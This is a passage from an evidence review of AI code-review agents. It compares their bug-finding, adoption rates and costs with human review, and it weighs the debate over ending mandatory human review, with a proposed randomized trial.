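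The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point per month between September 2023 and September 2025. Among rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell, while the share that conflicted with developers' intentions or preferences grew. CodeRabbit seems to have improved faster at analyzing code than at fitting its comments to what each team wanted.

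Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a filter could hide them. The best model reached an F1 score of 76%. If that score refers to rejected comments, a model that predicted rejection for every comment would score about 72%, so the filter may be less useful than the 76% suggests.

### Company deployments

Company records can include comments that nobody answered. The household appliance maker Beko introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4 in late 2023 and later required developers to label how they had handled each comment on their code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,408 labelled comments from three Beko projects. Developers had marked 73.8% as "Resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% as "Won't fix". The model is now obsolete, but the study shows how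 hard such records are to interpret.

The labels probably overstate how much code changed because of the reviewer's comments. Pull request authors marked about 1,040 comments as resolved, yet the paper reports only 157 commits (saved sets of edits) made after review comments, including comments from human reviewers. One commit can settle several comments, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests. But Cihan and colleagues suspect that some authors chose "Resolved" for comments they had not implemented.

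After the reviewer arrived, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The projects moved in different directions, however:

| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| online shop for business customers | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| collection of AI tools | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |

Extra comments could explain the slowdown, since the AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 per pull request and human reviewers about 0.3. Human comments did not decline significantly, so people were apparently not leaving the work to the AI. But the study had no comparison group and the later data include the summer holidays, so it cannot show that the AI reviewer caused the delay in two projects or the improvement in the third.

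An early trial at the telecoms company Ericsson was much smaller. Over 15 days, nine experienced developers tried a reviewer built on open models from the Llama 2 generation, as Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*. Four said it saved them time. Only two used it regularly, and two tried it only once. Developers commonly complained that the reviews merely explained the code or dealt with irrelevant matters.

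More recent company figures often come from businesses with something to sell. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, gave Cursor's Bugbot to 18 of its own engineers and reports that they completed more than twice as many pull requests. It adds that they shipped code differently rather than writing more of it. If they split the same work into smaller pull requests, the count would rise without any increase in output. Smaller changes may still be easier to review, as the experiments with human reviewers suggest.

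GitHub has counted more than 60 million Copilot reviews, and agents take part in over one in five reviews on the platform, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026). GitHub earns money from Copilot, and these figures measure how much developers use review agents, not how many bugs the agents catch.

### Why the rates differ so much

In another study of public projects, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) classified 70.7% of 53,086 agent comments as useful. They counted a comment as useful if a person had marked its thread as resolved or had replied that the issue was fixed. The share is more than four times the adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found, which shows how much the result depends on the definition. Nearly all the comments came from Copilot, Cursor and Codex.

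| Study | Comments included | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | agents' suggestions with replacement code | the merged line resembles the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit comments with a reply | the reply shows that the developer will act | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | agents' comments, with or without a reply | a person resolved the thread or reported a fix | 70.7% |
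| Cihan and colleagues | labelled comments on merged pull requests | the author chose "Resolved" | 73.8% |

In the free-shipping example, suppose an agent finds the coupon bug and suggests subtracting the coupon inside the shipping function. The developer fixes the checkout page instead and marks the thread as resolved without replying. Zhong and colleagues would not count the suggestion as adopted, because the developer didn't change the line the agent commented on. Lin and colleagues would leave the comment out, and Cynthia and colleagues would count it as useful.

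Suppose the agent also wrongly warns that the order total "might be text", and the developer resolves that thread too, to clear it from the page. Cynthia and colleagues would also count this comment as useful. A project can require authors to resolve every thread before merging, which gives them a reason to close threads they disagree with.

The products, projects and dates also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole range. Even a perfect record of what developers did would not show whether the comments were correct. Developers sometimes reject valid comments, as the replies to CodeRabbit show, and accept poor ones, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

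Like the usefulness scores in CR-Bench-v2, adoption rates leave out every bug the agent missed. A team can still use the rate to spot changes in its own reviewer if it keeps its definition of adoption the same and tracks the number of comments. A falling rate may mean that developers have started to ignore the tool.

### Review time and the queue

The best evidence on review time comes from a study of coding agents rather than review agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, uses records from Jellyfish's customers to compare firms that adopted coding agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison assumes that all the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version of the paper, which covers 655 firms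 and more than 720,000 engineers up to August 2026.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| lines of code | +44% |
| pull requests | +35.7% |
| time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| comments per change | +38.6% |
| completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |

Pull requests waited longer for a reviewer, and reviews took longer. The estimates are still changing as new data come in. The August version, which used data from 718 firms up to March, had ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed work.

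By November, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Buying the tools has not removed the bottleneck, likely in part because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a firm cannot quickly hire more of them. The study does not isolate the effect of the tools, so reviews might have slowed even more without them.

The slower reviews may have protected quality. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, even though firms produced much more code. Woodruff points out that such reports are a poor measure of failures in live systems, and that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

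Other evidence suggests that the need for human work limits the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in producing software, so large gains in coding lead to much smaller gains in released products. They find a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

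Osmani reports a much larger figure from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics. In its data on 22,000 developers, the median review took 441.5% longer as teams moved from low to high use of AI. This does not contradict the 56.1% figure, since the definitions and methods differ, but the Harvard study's estimate is more credible because it compares firms.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in public projects that had started to use coding agents and 228 in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Without the second group, these changes could have been mistaken for complacency caused by the agents.

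In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers said that AI made their reviews faster and better. Yet those who used it did not report less difficulty in keeping up with pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). The number of pull requests may have grown as fast as AI saved time, or the developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to use it.

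### Do people still read the code?

Studies disagree about whether human review is disappearing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agent-written pull requests in public projects merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But He and colleagues found less human review over time at the company that had asked its engineers for twice as many pull requests, and Faros also reports a rise in unreviewed merges.

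Whether agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. Agent-written code gets more independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found both choices defensible, and concluded that records of this kind cannot be used to explain what is happening without a theory of how review works.

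The researchers collected blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions about code review, had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100, and used the labels to build a map of 67 supposed causes and effects. According to one common account, agents produce more code, reviewers skim it to keep up, and the team gradually loses its understanding of the system, which makes later reviews worse too. Another account is that AI code looks so polished that reviewers check it less carefully.

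Practitioners broadly agree that fully automated review is faster, but they disagree about its effect on quality and security. One writer says CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, while another complains that automated reviewers find style issues and miss bugs that appear only under heavy load. Many also argue that automation weakens shared ownership of the code, because colleagues no longer learn from reading each other's changes.

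This collection is useful for finding hypotheses but not for testing them. The number of people who make a claim is poor evidence for it, because people with strong views write more than others, some of the writers sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts.

Survey respondents at least all answer the same questions. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which gains if companies worry about their reviews, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote.

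In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% must work in organisations that do both. The manual reviews may be shallow, though. When asked how well they understand AI-generated changes, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

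Thirty-eight percent of respondents thought reviews had become slower since their organisations adopted AI, while 25% thought they had become faster. This fits the Harvard results, but these are only impressions, and the survey did not separate review tools from coding tools.

Most of these organisations could not tell from their own records whether AI review lets more bugs through. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped bugs, while 30% said their organisations track AI token use.

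## What agent review and human review cost

In July 2026, a leading model could review a code change for about $3 in tokens. The time people spend reviewing code themselves or checking an agent's findings costs far more.

### The cost of one real bug

An agent review can cost a team money in five ways:

- the tokens that the model reads and writes
- the time the author loses while waiting for the review
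- the time people spend checking findings, including false ones
- the damage when someone acts on a bad finding
- the bugs that escape anyway

The first four determine the cost of each real bug that the review finds:

cost per real bug found = (T + W + n × m × w + D) ÷ (q × r)

T is the token cost of one review, and W is the cost of waiting. A person spends m minutes checking each of n findings, at a cost of w per minute. D is the average damage from bad fixes. In the denominator, q is the share of changes that contain a bug, and r is the share of those bugs that the reviewer finds.

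Suppose a developer costs an employer $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute, one change in ten contains a bug, and the reviewer is Claude Opus 5. In CRBugBench, its top five findings included 71.9% of the known bugs. The token cost also comes from that benchmark, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Part of the bill | Assumption | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| tokens | average for Opus 5 | $2.97 |
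| waiting | the author loses 2 minutes switching tasks | $3.00 |
| checking | 5 findings at 5 minutes each | $37.50 |
| bad fixes | 1 review in 100 causes damage that takes 2 hours to repair | $1.80 |
| total | | $45.27 |

The cost per real bug found is $45.27 ÷ (0.1 × 0.719), or about $630. Only $41 of that is for tokens. The true cost could be lower, because some of the other findings may also be real bugs and the agent may report less on changes without bugs.

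Review saves money only if the extra cost of an escaped bug, E, is greater than the $630 spent per real bug found, which is seven hours of a developer's time at these wages. Without review, a team pays an average of qE per change. With review, it pays for the review plus q(1 − r)E. In the projects that Menzies and colleagues examined, the median fix during later testing took at most 33 minutes, or about $50 of a developer's time. A bug that testing would catch anyway is therefore not worth $630 to find in review, but one that would take down a shop's checkout could be.

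The same formula works for a human reviewer. A colleague who spends 30 minutes on each change and catches half of the bugs costs $45 per change, or $900 per bug, not counting the time the author spends waiting. The agent is cheaper than this colleague if people need less than about seven and a half minutes to check each finding. If they need ten minutes, the agent costs about $1,150 per bug.

That number of minutes matters more than any listed price, but CRBugBench did not measure it. The closest figure comes from Du and colleagues, who report that developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning from a conventional bug-finding tool. A finding with a clear explanation and a failing input should take less time to check. Screening the Tencent warnings with a language model cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning. In the worked example, a filter at the higher price would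 pay for itself by removing one false finding in 60, provided it removed no real bugs.

A team that keeps its human reviewers should count only the bugs that the agent finds and the reviewers miss. If the reviewers have already caught half of the bugs, five changes in 100 still contain a bug. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, so finding each additional bug would cost about $1,400.

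### Token prices and running costs

Yang and colleagues recorded the estimated cost and duration of every review in CRBugBench. The table averages the results for bugs caught before the merge and bugs found after it.

| Model | Bugs found in top five findings | Cost per review | Minutes | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | $2.97 | 9.8 | 2.9 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | $1.76 | 7.2 | 1.4 million |
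| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | $1.77 | 4.5 | 1.3 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | $0.62 | 3.7 | 2.8 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0% | $1.39 | 10.4 | 3.9 million |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | $0.13 | 5.4 | 1.5 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | $0.24 | 2.5 | 1.1 million |

GPT-5.6 Luna found 78% as many bugs as Opus 5 for 21% of the price. It also reports half as many findings, about three per review, so people have less to check. Under the assumptions of the worked example, Luna would cost about $520 per bug found. Each additional bug that Opus 5 catches would cost about $1,000, and less than $150 of that comes from its higher token price. Whether to pay for Opus 5 therefore depends mostly on how much a missed bug costs and how quickly developers can dismiss a false finding.

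Opus 5 read 2.9 million tokens per review because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, called cached input. Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer and stronger model, costs $8, $0.20 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text in the cache for five minutes. These prices explain the cost of an average Opus 5 review, and they also show what the same number of tokens would cost with Fable 5.2:

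| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cached input | 2.8 million | $1.40 | $0.56 |
| new input | 95,000 | $0.59 | $0.95 |
| output | 39,000 | $0.98 | $1.56 |
| total | | $2.97 | $3.07 |

Fable 5.2 costs 60% more for new input and output, but the total cost is almost the same because most of the tokens are cached. Fable 5.2 might use more or fewer tokens on a real review, so the last column is only an illustration. Without caching, the Opus 5 review would have cost about $15.

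Ready-made products can cost much more than a single agent. Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison* cites Anthropic's own pages as saying that a review by Anthropic's hosted Code Review product costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average. Codacy sells code-review software itself, and the price dates from before the latest models. The price doesn't show how many more bugs the product catches than a $3 review.

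The total cost also depends on how often the review runs. Anthropic warns that reviewing every update to a pull request costs the most. At the prices Codacy quotes, reviewing a pull request that the author updates three times would cost $60 to $100. Teams can start reviews by hand instead, and Anthropic lets administrators set a monthly spending cap.

GitHub's prices are harder to predict. Since June 2026, customers have paid for a Copilot review's model tokens in credits and for the computer that runs the review by the minute, according to Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*.

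### What extra spending buys

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to spend more on a review: letting the model reason for longer, asking it for more findings and adding agents.

Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The last step added only about one percentage point, since Luna already detected 55.9% at "xhigh", the setting used for the main comparison.

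The standard prompt tells the model to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks for comprehensive findings, ranked by severity. The table compares this prompt with several multi-agent set-ups, all using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Set-up | Change in bugs found (percentage points) | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent, standard prompt | – | $1.77 | 4.5 |
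| one agent, comprehensive prompt | +5.3 | $1.59 | 6.9 |
| a second agent improves the review | +2.2 | $3.62 | 10.8 |
| three reviews by the same model, merged | +3.5 | $6.31 | 16.8 |
| three reviews by different models, merged | +2.5 | $6.24 | 19.1 |
| five reviews by the same model, merged | +4.7 | $9.77 | 25.2 |
| an orchestrator with sub-agents | +1.2 | $6.44 | 9.7 |

The multi-agent set-ups gained 2.8 points on average at 3.7 times the cost, while the longer list of findings gained more and cost slightly less. Merging five reviews cost about $170 in tokens for each additional bug found. Every change in CRBugBench has a known bug, so the cost would be about $1,700 per additional bug in a code base where only one change in ten has one.

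Merging reviews from different models worked no better than merging reviews from one model. This fits the writer-reviewer experiments, which gave only weak evidence that model diversity helps, although a difference of one point could easily be chance. The orchestrator's average gain was small because it found 6.0 points more of the bugs that human reviewers had missed but 3.7 points fewer of those they had caught.

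The comprehensive prompt raised detection most for Opus 4.8 (5.8 points), but Opus 5's detection fell by about 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that newer models already do what such prompts are meant to make them do.

The prompt also raised the number of findings per review, from 2.8 to 4.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 6.3 to 10.0 for Opus 5. At five minutes each, the extra findings from Opus 4.8 would cost about $14 per change to check, compared with 18 cents for the extra tokens. A team can avoid much of this cost by reading only the top few findings.

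Changing the harness can also raise costs unexpectedly. Opus 5 cost much more to run in Claude Code than in GitHub's command-line tool because it started an average of nine sub-agents per review. Opus 4.8 had started almost none in Claude Code. Despite the extra sub-agents, Claude Code found fewer bugs than GitHub's tool.

### When a better writer is cheaper than a review

Money spent on a reviewer could instead pay for a better writer. Xiang and colleagues recorded the cost of each pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in Codex on their 116 programming problems. The last column below gives the extra cost over Codex alone, divided by the number of extra correct programs.

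| Arrangement | Correct programs | Cost per task | Seconds per task | Cost per extra correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 83 | $0.190 | 38.5 | – |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 98 | $0.312 | 67.9 | $0.95 |
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 104 | $0.443 | 112.4 | $1.40 |
| Claude alone | 106 | $0.226 | 86.2 | $0.18 |

Adding Claude's review costs $0.253 per task, or about $29 for all 116 tasks, and produces 21 more correct programs, at $1.40 each. Compared with Codex reviewing its own work, Claude's review produces six more correct programs, at an added cost of about $2.50 each.

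Claude working alone cost about half as much as Codex with Claude's review, took less time and passed two more tasks. Switching the writer from Codex to Claude cost only 18 cents per extra correct program, so the review made sense only for a team that had to use Codex as the writer. Neither reviewer improved Claude's own drafts, so a second pass by Claude added 72% to the cost with no benefit.

All these costs are tiny because the programs are short and nobody had to read the findings. In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang says smaller companies may find the extra accuracy worthwhile for critical code but harder to justify for everyday changes.

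Adversarial Review is a more expensive example. It used 4.5 times as many tokens as an unreviewed agent and solved 18 more of the 500 SWE-bench issues, so each additional solution took about as many tokens as 97 unreviewed attempts. If an unreviewed attempt cost $1, each additional solution would cost $97, assuming the gain is real. Qiu and Gill suggest using the protocol only when the agent is uncertain or the change touches risky code.

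### What makes a change expensive to review

Token costs vary widely between pull requests. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues studied why, using 465 pull requests that coding agents had written in 246 open-source repositories. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. They ran their four reviewers (for security, performance, design and logic) and their fixing agent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

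Diff size was the strongest predictor of token use. Reviewing twice as many changed lines took 25% to 51% more tokens, depending on the model. Because token use grows more slowly than diff size, reviewing a change as two equal halves would take roughly 32% to 60% more tokens in total, adding about $1 to $2 to a $3 review. The extra expense may be worthwhile, since both people and agents seem to find more bugs in smaller changes.

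The team mainly asked whether poorly structured code takes more tokens to review. It measured structure with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains problems such as long functions or deeply nested conditions. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, the company that sells the metric. For changes of equal size, each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. Reviewing a typical healthy change (9.7) would therefore take 22% to 35% fewer tokens than reviewing a typical unhealthy one (2.8) of the same size.

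The length of the files explains most of this. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group, and the agents could read only 500 lines at a time. After adjustment for file length, the association with CodeHealth was no longer significant for any model. Splitting up long files is therefore the practical step, because raising their CodeHealth scores without shortening them might save nothing.

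Agents used about 85% of the tokens on reviewing and about 15% on fixing. They took more steps to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments, so each comment took more work. The study did not check whether the comments were correct, so it cannot give a cost per real bug.

A few runaway reviews can also push costs over budget. During the study, some agents opened generated files with lines millions of characters long. One agent used 1.8 million input tokens, at least a hundred times the normal amount for a similar change, and its record showed no error. The team fixed this by hiding any line longer than 2,000 characters. A company that runs its own reviewer could do the same and set a token limit for each review.

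### The hours people spend

Human review is expensive mainly because developers do so much of it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues at a large software company in July and August 2026, the median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. At $90 an hour, that costs $540 to $900 per developer per week. Eight hours of a developer's time costs as much as about 240 Opus 5 reviews, not counting the time people spend reading those reviews. The survey invited only people who had recently commented on code, so the median for all developers at the company may be lower.

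AI-written code seems to make this work harder. In the same survey, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. An agent that finds bugs does not necessarily reduce this effort. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through an AI review before they submit a change. The author then checks the findings, and colleagues see a cleaner version.

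Waiting for a person also takes much longer than waiting for an agent. At Beko, pull requests took almost six hours on average to close even before the company introduced an AI reviewer. Ten more minutes of agent review would hardly matter there, but an agent that approves changes without a person could save most of that time.

At the company that asked its engineers for twice as many pull requests, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. They compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. The AI-written changes received 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers think reviewers gave these changes more attention, though the changes may also have been more complex in ways the data do not show.

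The number of changes per reviewer doubled at that company, but the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Human review can therefore look cheaper per change because people do less of it. A silent approval takes little time, but if the reviewer barely reads the code, the cost per bug found could be very high. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that share would not reflect bugs that nobody had noticed yet.

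Adding an AI reviewer can increase the work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with projects that did not. Two of its three measures of maintainers' workload rose after adoption. Contributors submitted more pull requests in the first month, and human-written ones became smaller, with 14.1% fewer added lines and 33.8% fewer changed files. Somebody still has to understand each of these smaller changes and decide whether to merge it. A tool that makes each review less work can therefore increase a team's total workload if it also attracts more changes.

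## What would show that agent review is worth as much as human review

An agent can find bugs more cheaply than a colleague does and still be a poor replacement for that colleague. "As good as human review" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Agents find as many bugs. | People and agents review the same changes, and nobody selects those changes by what either side caught. |
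| The final code is as good. | Researchers follow the merged code for months and count escaped bugs, damage from bad fixes and maintenance work. |
| Each bug found costs less. | The full cost of each kind of review, including the time people spend checking findings, divided by the real bugs it finds. |
| Agents can replace people. | The code stays as good when no colleague reviews it, and the team still understands it and can answer for it. |

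People often use evidence for one claim about agent review to argue for another. CRBugBench measures how many known bugs agents find, but it cannot show that they find as many as people do, because its 50% figure for people reflects how the researchers chose the bugs. Even if agents found more bugs than people in a fair comparison, that would not prove that the final code is as good, because an agent's fixes can break working code. Finding more bugs for less money would not justify removing human reviewers either, because they catch some bugs that agents miss.

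### The case for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for replacing human review with agent review. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. They can trace data through a whole program, check every commit against the full test suite, enforce naming conventions and write explanations for the team as changes merge.

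Monperrus argues that requiring a person to review agent-written code fails in two ways. Reviewers cannot spot subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right. They also cannot read any faster, so the review queue grows whenever agents write more. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and cases where an agent reports that it is unsure.

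The article presents no new experiment, so much depends on the studies it cites. Several do not support the point:

- For the claim that agents match trained human reviewers, Monperrus cites CodeReviewer, a 2022 model that predates today's coding agents. Yang and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that treat human comments as the right answer, which is a poor measure of bugs found.
- The other source for that claim is "Automated code review in practice", which Monperrus credits to Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn. The reference appears to be wrong, since this is the title of Cihan and colleagues' study of the appliance maker Beko. That study recorded how developers responded to an AI reviewer and did not compare the bugs it found with those people found.
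- For the claim that AI scanners outperform many manual reviewers on security benchmarks, Monperrus cites a comparison of agents and professionals in penetration testing, which means attacking running systems rather than reviewing code.
- For the claim that developers with AI submit more pull requests, the source is a 2023 experiment with GitHub Copilot. A longer draft by Monperrus describes its result as a 55% gain in speed on a task.
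- For the claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, the source dates from 2015, before such code existed.

The Harvard study of firms that adopted coding agents is better evidence that the bottleneck is real, but removing the reviewer is only one response to it. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said it helped most when their organisations gave reviewers time and resources, moved checking earlier, and directed reviewers' attention to what mattered most.

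The claim about "every" purpose is weaker. Monperrus takes four goals from Bacchelli and Bird, but the programmers they studied gave six main reasons for review. The four goals leave out alternative solutions and shared ownership of the code. They include team awareness, but Monperrus does not argue separately that agents can provide it. The case for replacement also depends on how well agents detect defects compared with people, which the longer draft lists as future research.

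### Which changes still need a person

Yang and colleagues conclude from CRBugBench that agents should review code unattended only when a change is narrow and has minor consequences. They want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything consequential. They expect this limit to change as models improve and advise teams to measure agents on their own repositories.

Both positions keep people for risky changes and let agents handle some others alone, but they differ over ordinary work. Monperrus considers an agent's approval sufficient for incremental features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). There is some reason to doubt this for bug fixes, because agents in CRBugBench were more likely to overlook a new bug in them. Opus 5's lead over other models also narrowed on refactoring.

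Monperrus's best reply is that agents should be compared with the reviews people actually do. Some of those are approvals without comment, as at the company He and colleagues studied, and a team loses little by removing a reviewer who barely reads the code. Agents are also improving quickly.

The strongest counterargument is that a team can't tell from a higher average which bugs its agent will miss. The misses are concentrated among bugs that take knowledge of the project to find. As a safeguard, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a merge, but even models from different companies miss some of the same bugs.

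The disagreement comes down to a number nobody has measured, which is how many bugs an overloaded human reviewer still catches.

### Knowledge and accountability

Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies directly to Monperrus. Allspaw calls Monperrus's reasoning a "substitution myth", the idea that a person is redundant if their work can be divided into functions and a machine can perform each one. This leaves out the judgement that connects the functions.

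When an experienced engineer cannot follow a change, the code may be too complex or its purpose unclear, so the confusion is itself a finding. A colleague may ask whether the change should exist, or know that the legal department has just banned logging a certain field. A reviewer who is accountable for an approval also has a reason to read carefully.

Allspaw gives examples rather than measurements, and a better set-up could fix some of the problems they describe. For instance, a team can write the logging rule into the agent's instructions, provided someone thinks of it. Allspaw also argues that models are poor at noticing what is missing, but in Farrag's test of design documents, a model noticed nearly all the missing decisions once it could also read the conversation that led to the document.

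What human reviewers learn from each other is harder to replace. An agent can explain every change in writing, but a team gains nothing from explanations that nobody reads. Monperrus concedes that informal conversations would decline and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. Those also take developers' time, so any estimate of the hours saved by ending human review should subtract that time.

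Agarwal and colleagues have turned parts of this dispute into testable propositions. For example, they propose that careful review increases shared ownership and knowledge transfer, while automated review undermines both.

Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that nobody has to read every line, but that every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to release it. This would ease the review bottleneck, but it is unclear how well someone can answer for code they have not read.

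### Changes that already merge without a colleague

The largest record of unattended review comes from Meta. Adams and colleagues report that its system reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

These ratios mostly cannot be credited to the reviewer, because the system selects changes that look safe. One of its filters is a risk score, which Adams and colleagues illustrate with an example where flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At those rates, incidents would be 13.5 times as common among flagged changes as among the rest, whoever reviewed them. The revert and incident rates also cover every change the system reviewed, including some that it passed on to people.

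Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal. They add that experts who examined the incidents apparently judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them, which is mildly encouraging for low-risk changes. Meta could get much stronger evidence by sending a random half of the changes its system has cleared for human review anyway.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta system, which helps developers review their own changes. They can then merge the changes without a colleague reviewing them first. The system infers the purpose of a change from the developer's conversation with the coding agent, measures how far the code departs from that purpose, and highlights the parts most worth reading. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues report no defects attributed to self-reviewed changes since launch. This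 is more reassuring the more changes it covers, because if n changes produce no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% after 300 changes. The evidence is also weaker because the rollout was gradual rather than randomised.

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether zero, one or two people must approve a change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by over 40%. If the figures were exactly double and 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. There was no comparison group, and the models, tools and kind of work could all have changed over those months.

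### A fair trial

A trial could avoid these problems by assigning changes at random:

1. The researchers enrol every change that a set of repositories receives during a fixed period and record its risk level.
2. Within each repository and risk level, a computer assigns each change to a colleague, an agent or both. In the combined group, the colleague reviews the code before seeing the agent's findings, to limit anchoring.
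3. Each change stays in its assigned group for the analysis, even if a worried developer asks for an extra review. Otherwise the hardest changes could drop out of the agent group.
4. The researchers follow each change for, say, 90 days after the merge. They count escaped bugs, reverts, later maintenance work and the total time people spend, including repairs.
5. Assessors trace each bug to the change that caused it and grade its severity. They see the code and the bug report, but no review comments or approvals.

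The researchers should set the severity weights beforehand, for example 1 point for a cosmetic fault, 10 for a broken feature and 100 for an outage. They should also conceal which kind of review the code received, because people judge code differently when they think AI was involved, as the experiment with security fixes showed.

No single outcome is enough to judge review by. Reverts are an imperfect measure because developers revert some changes as a precaution and fix many bugs without reverting anything. Follow-up fixes can mislead too. A study by He and colleagues found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request within a week of an AI-written change than after another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, which suggests they were busier overall. A trial should therefore also measure an outcome that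 review ought not to affect, as a check.

Escaped bugs are also counted only if someone notices them. If nobody has read the agent-reviewed code, its bugs may take longer to find, which would make the agent's reviews look better than they are. Thoroughly inspecting a random sample of code from every group would reduce this problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for long-term studies that connect the evidence available during review with later defects and maintenance.

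Measuring the effect on a team's knowledge requires assigning whole teams to the three groups for several months, then testing how quickly they can explain and repair code that a teammate's agent wrote. Assigning individual changes would not isolate this effect, because the same developers would work in all three groups.

### How many changes it would take

A trial that finds no significant difference between two kinds of review has not shown that they are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), for example, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each other's patches for 12 GitHub issues. Of 40 completed runs, four passed the hidden tests before review, and the same four passed afterwards. If the runs were independent, a reviewer that fixes 8% of faulty patches would have about a one in 20 chance of fixing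 none of the other 36. The result is less certain than that because the runs repeated the same issues. Shakhabov does not claim that review is useless, and notes that judging whether review can end would require a comparison with human reviewers.
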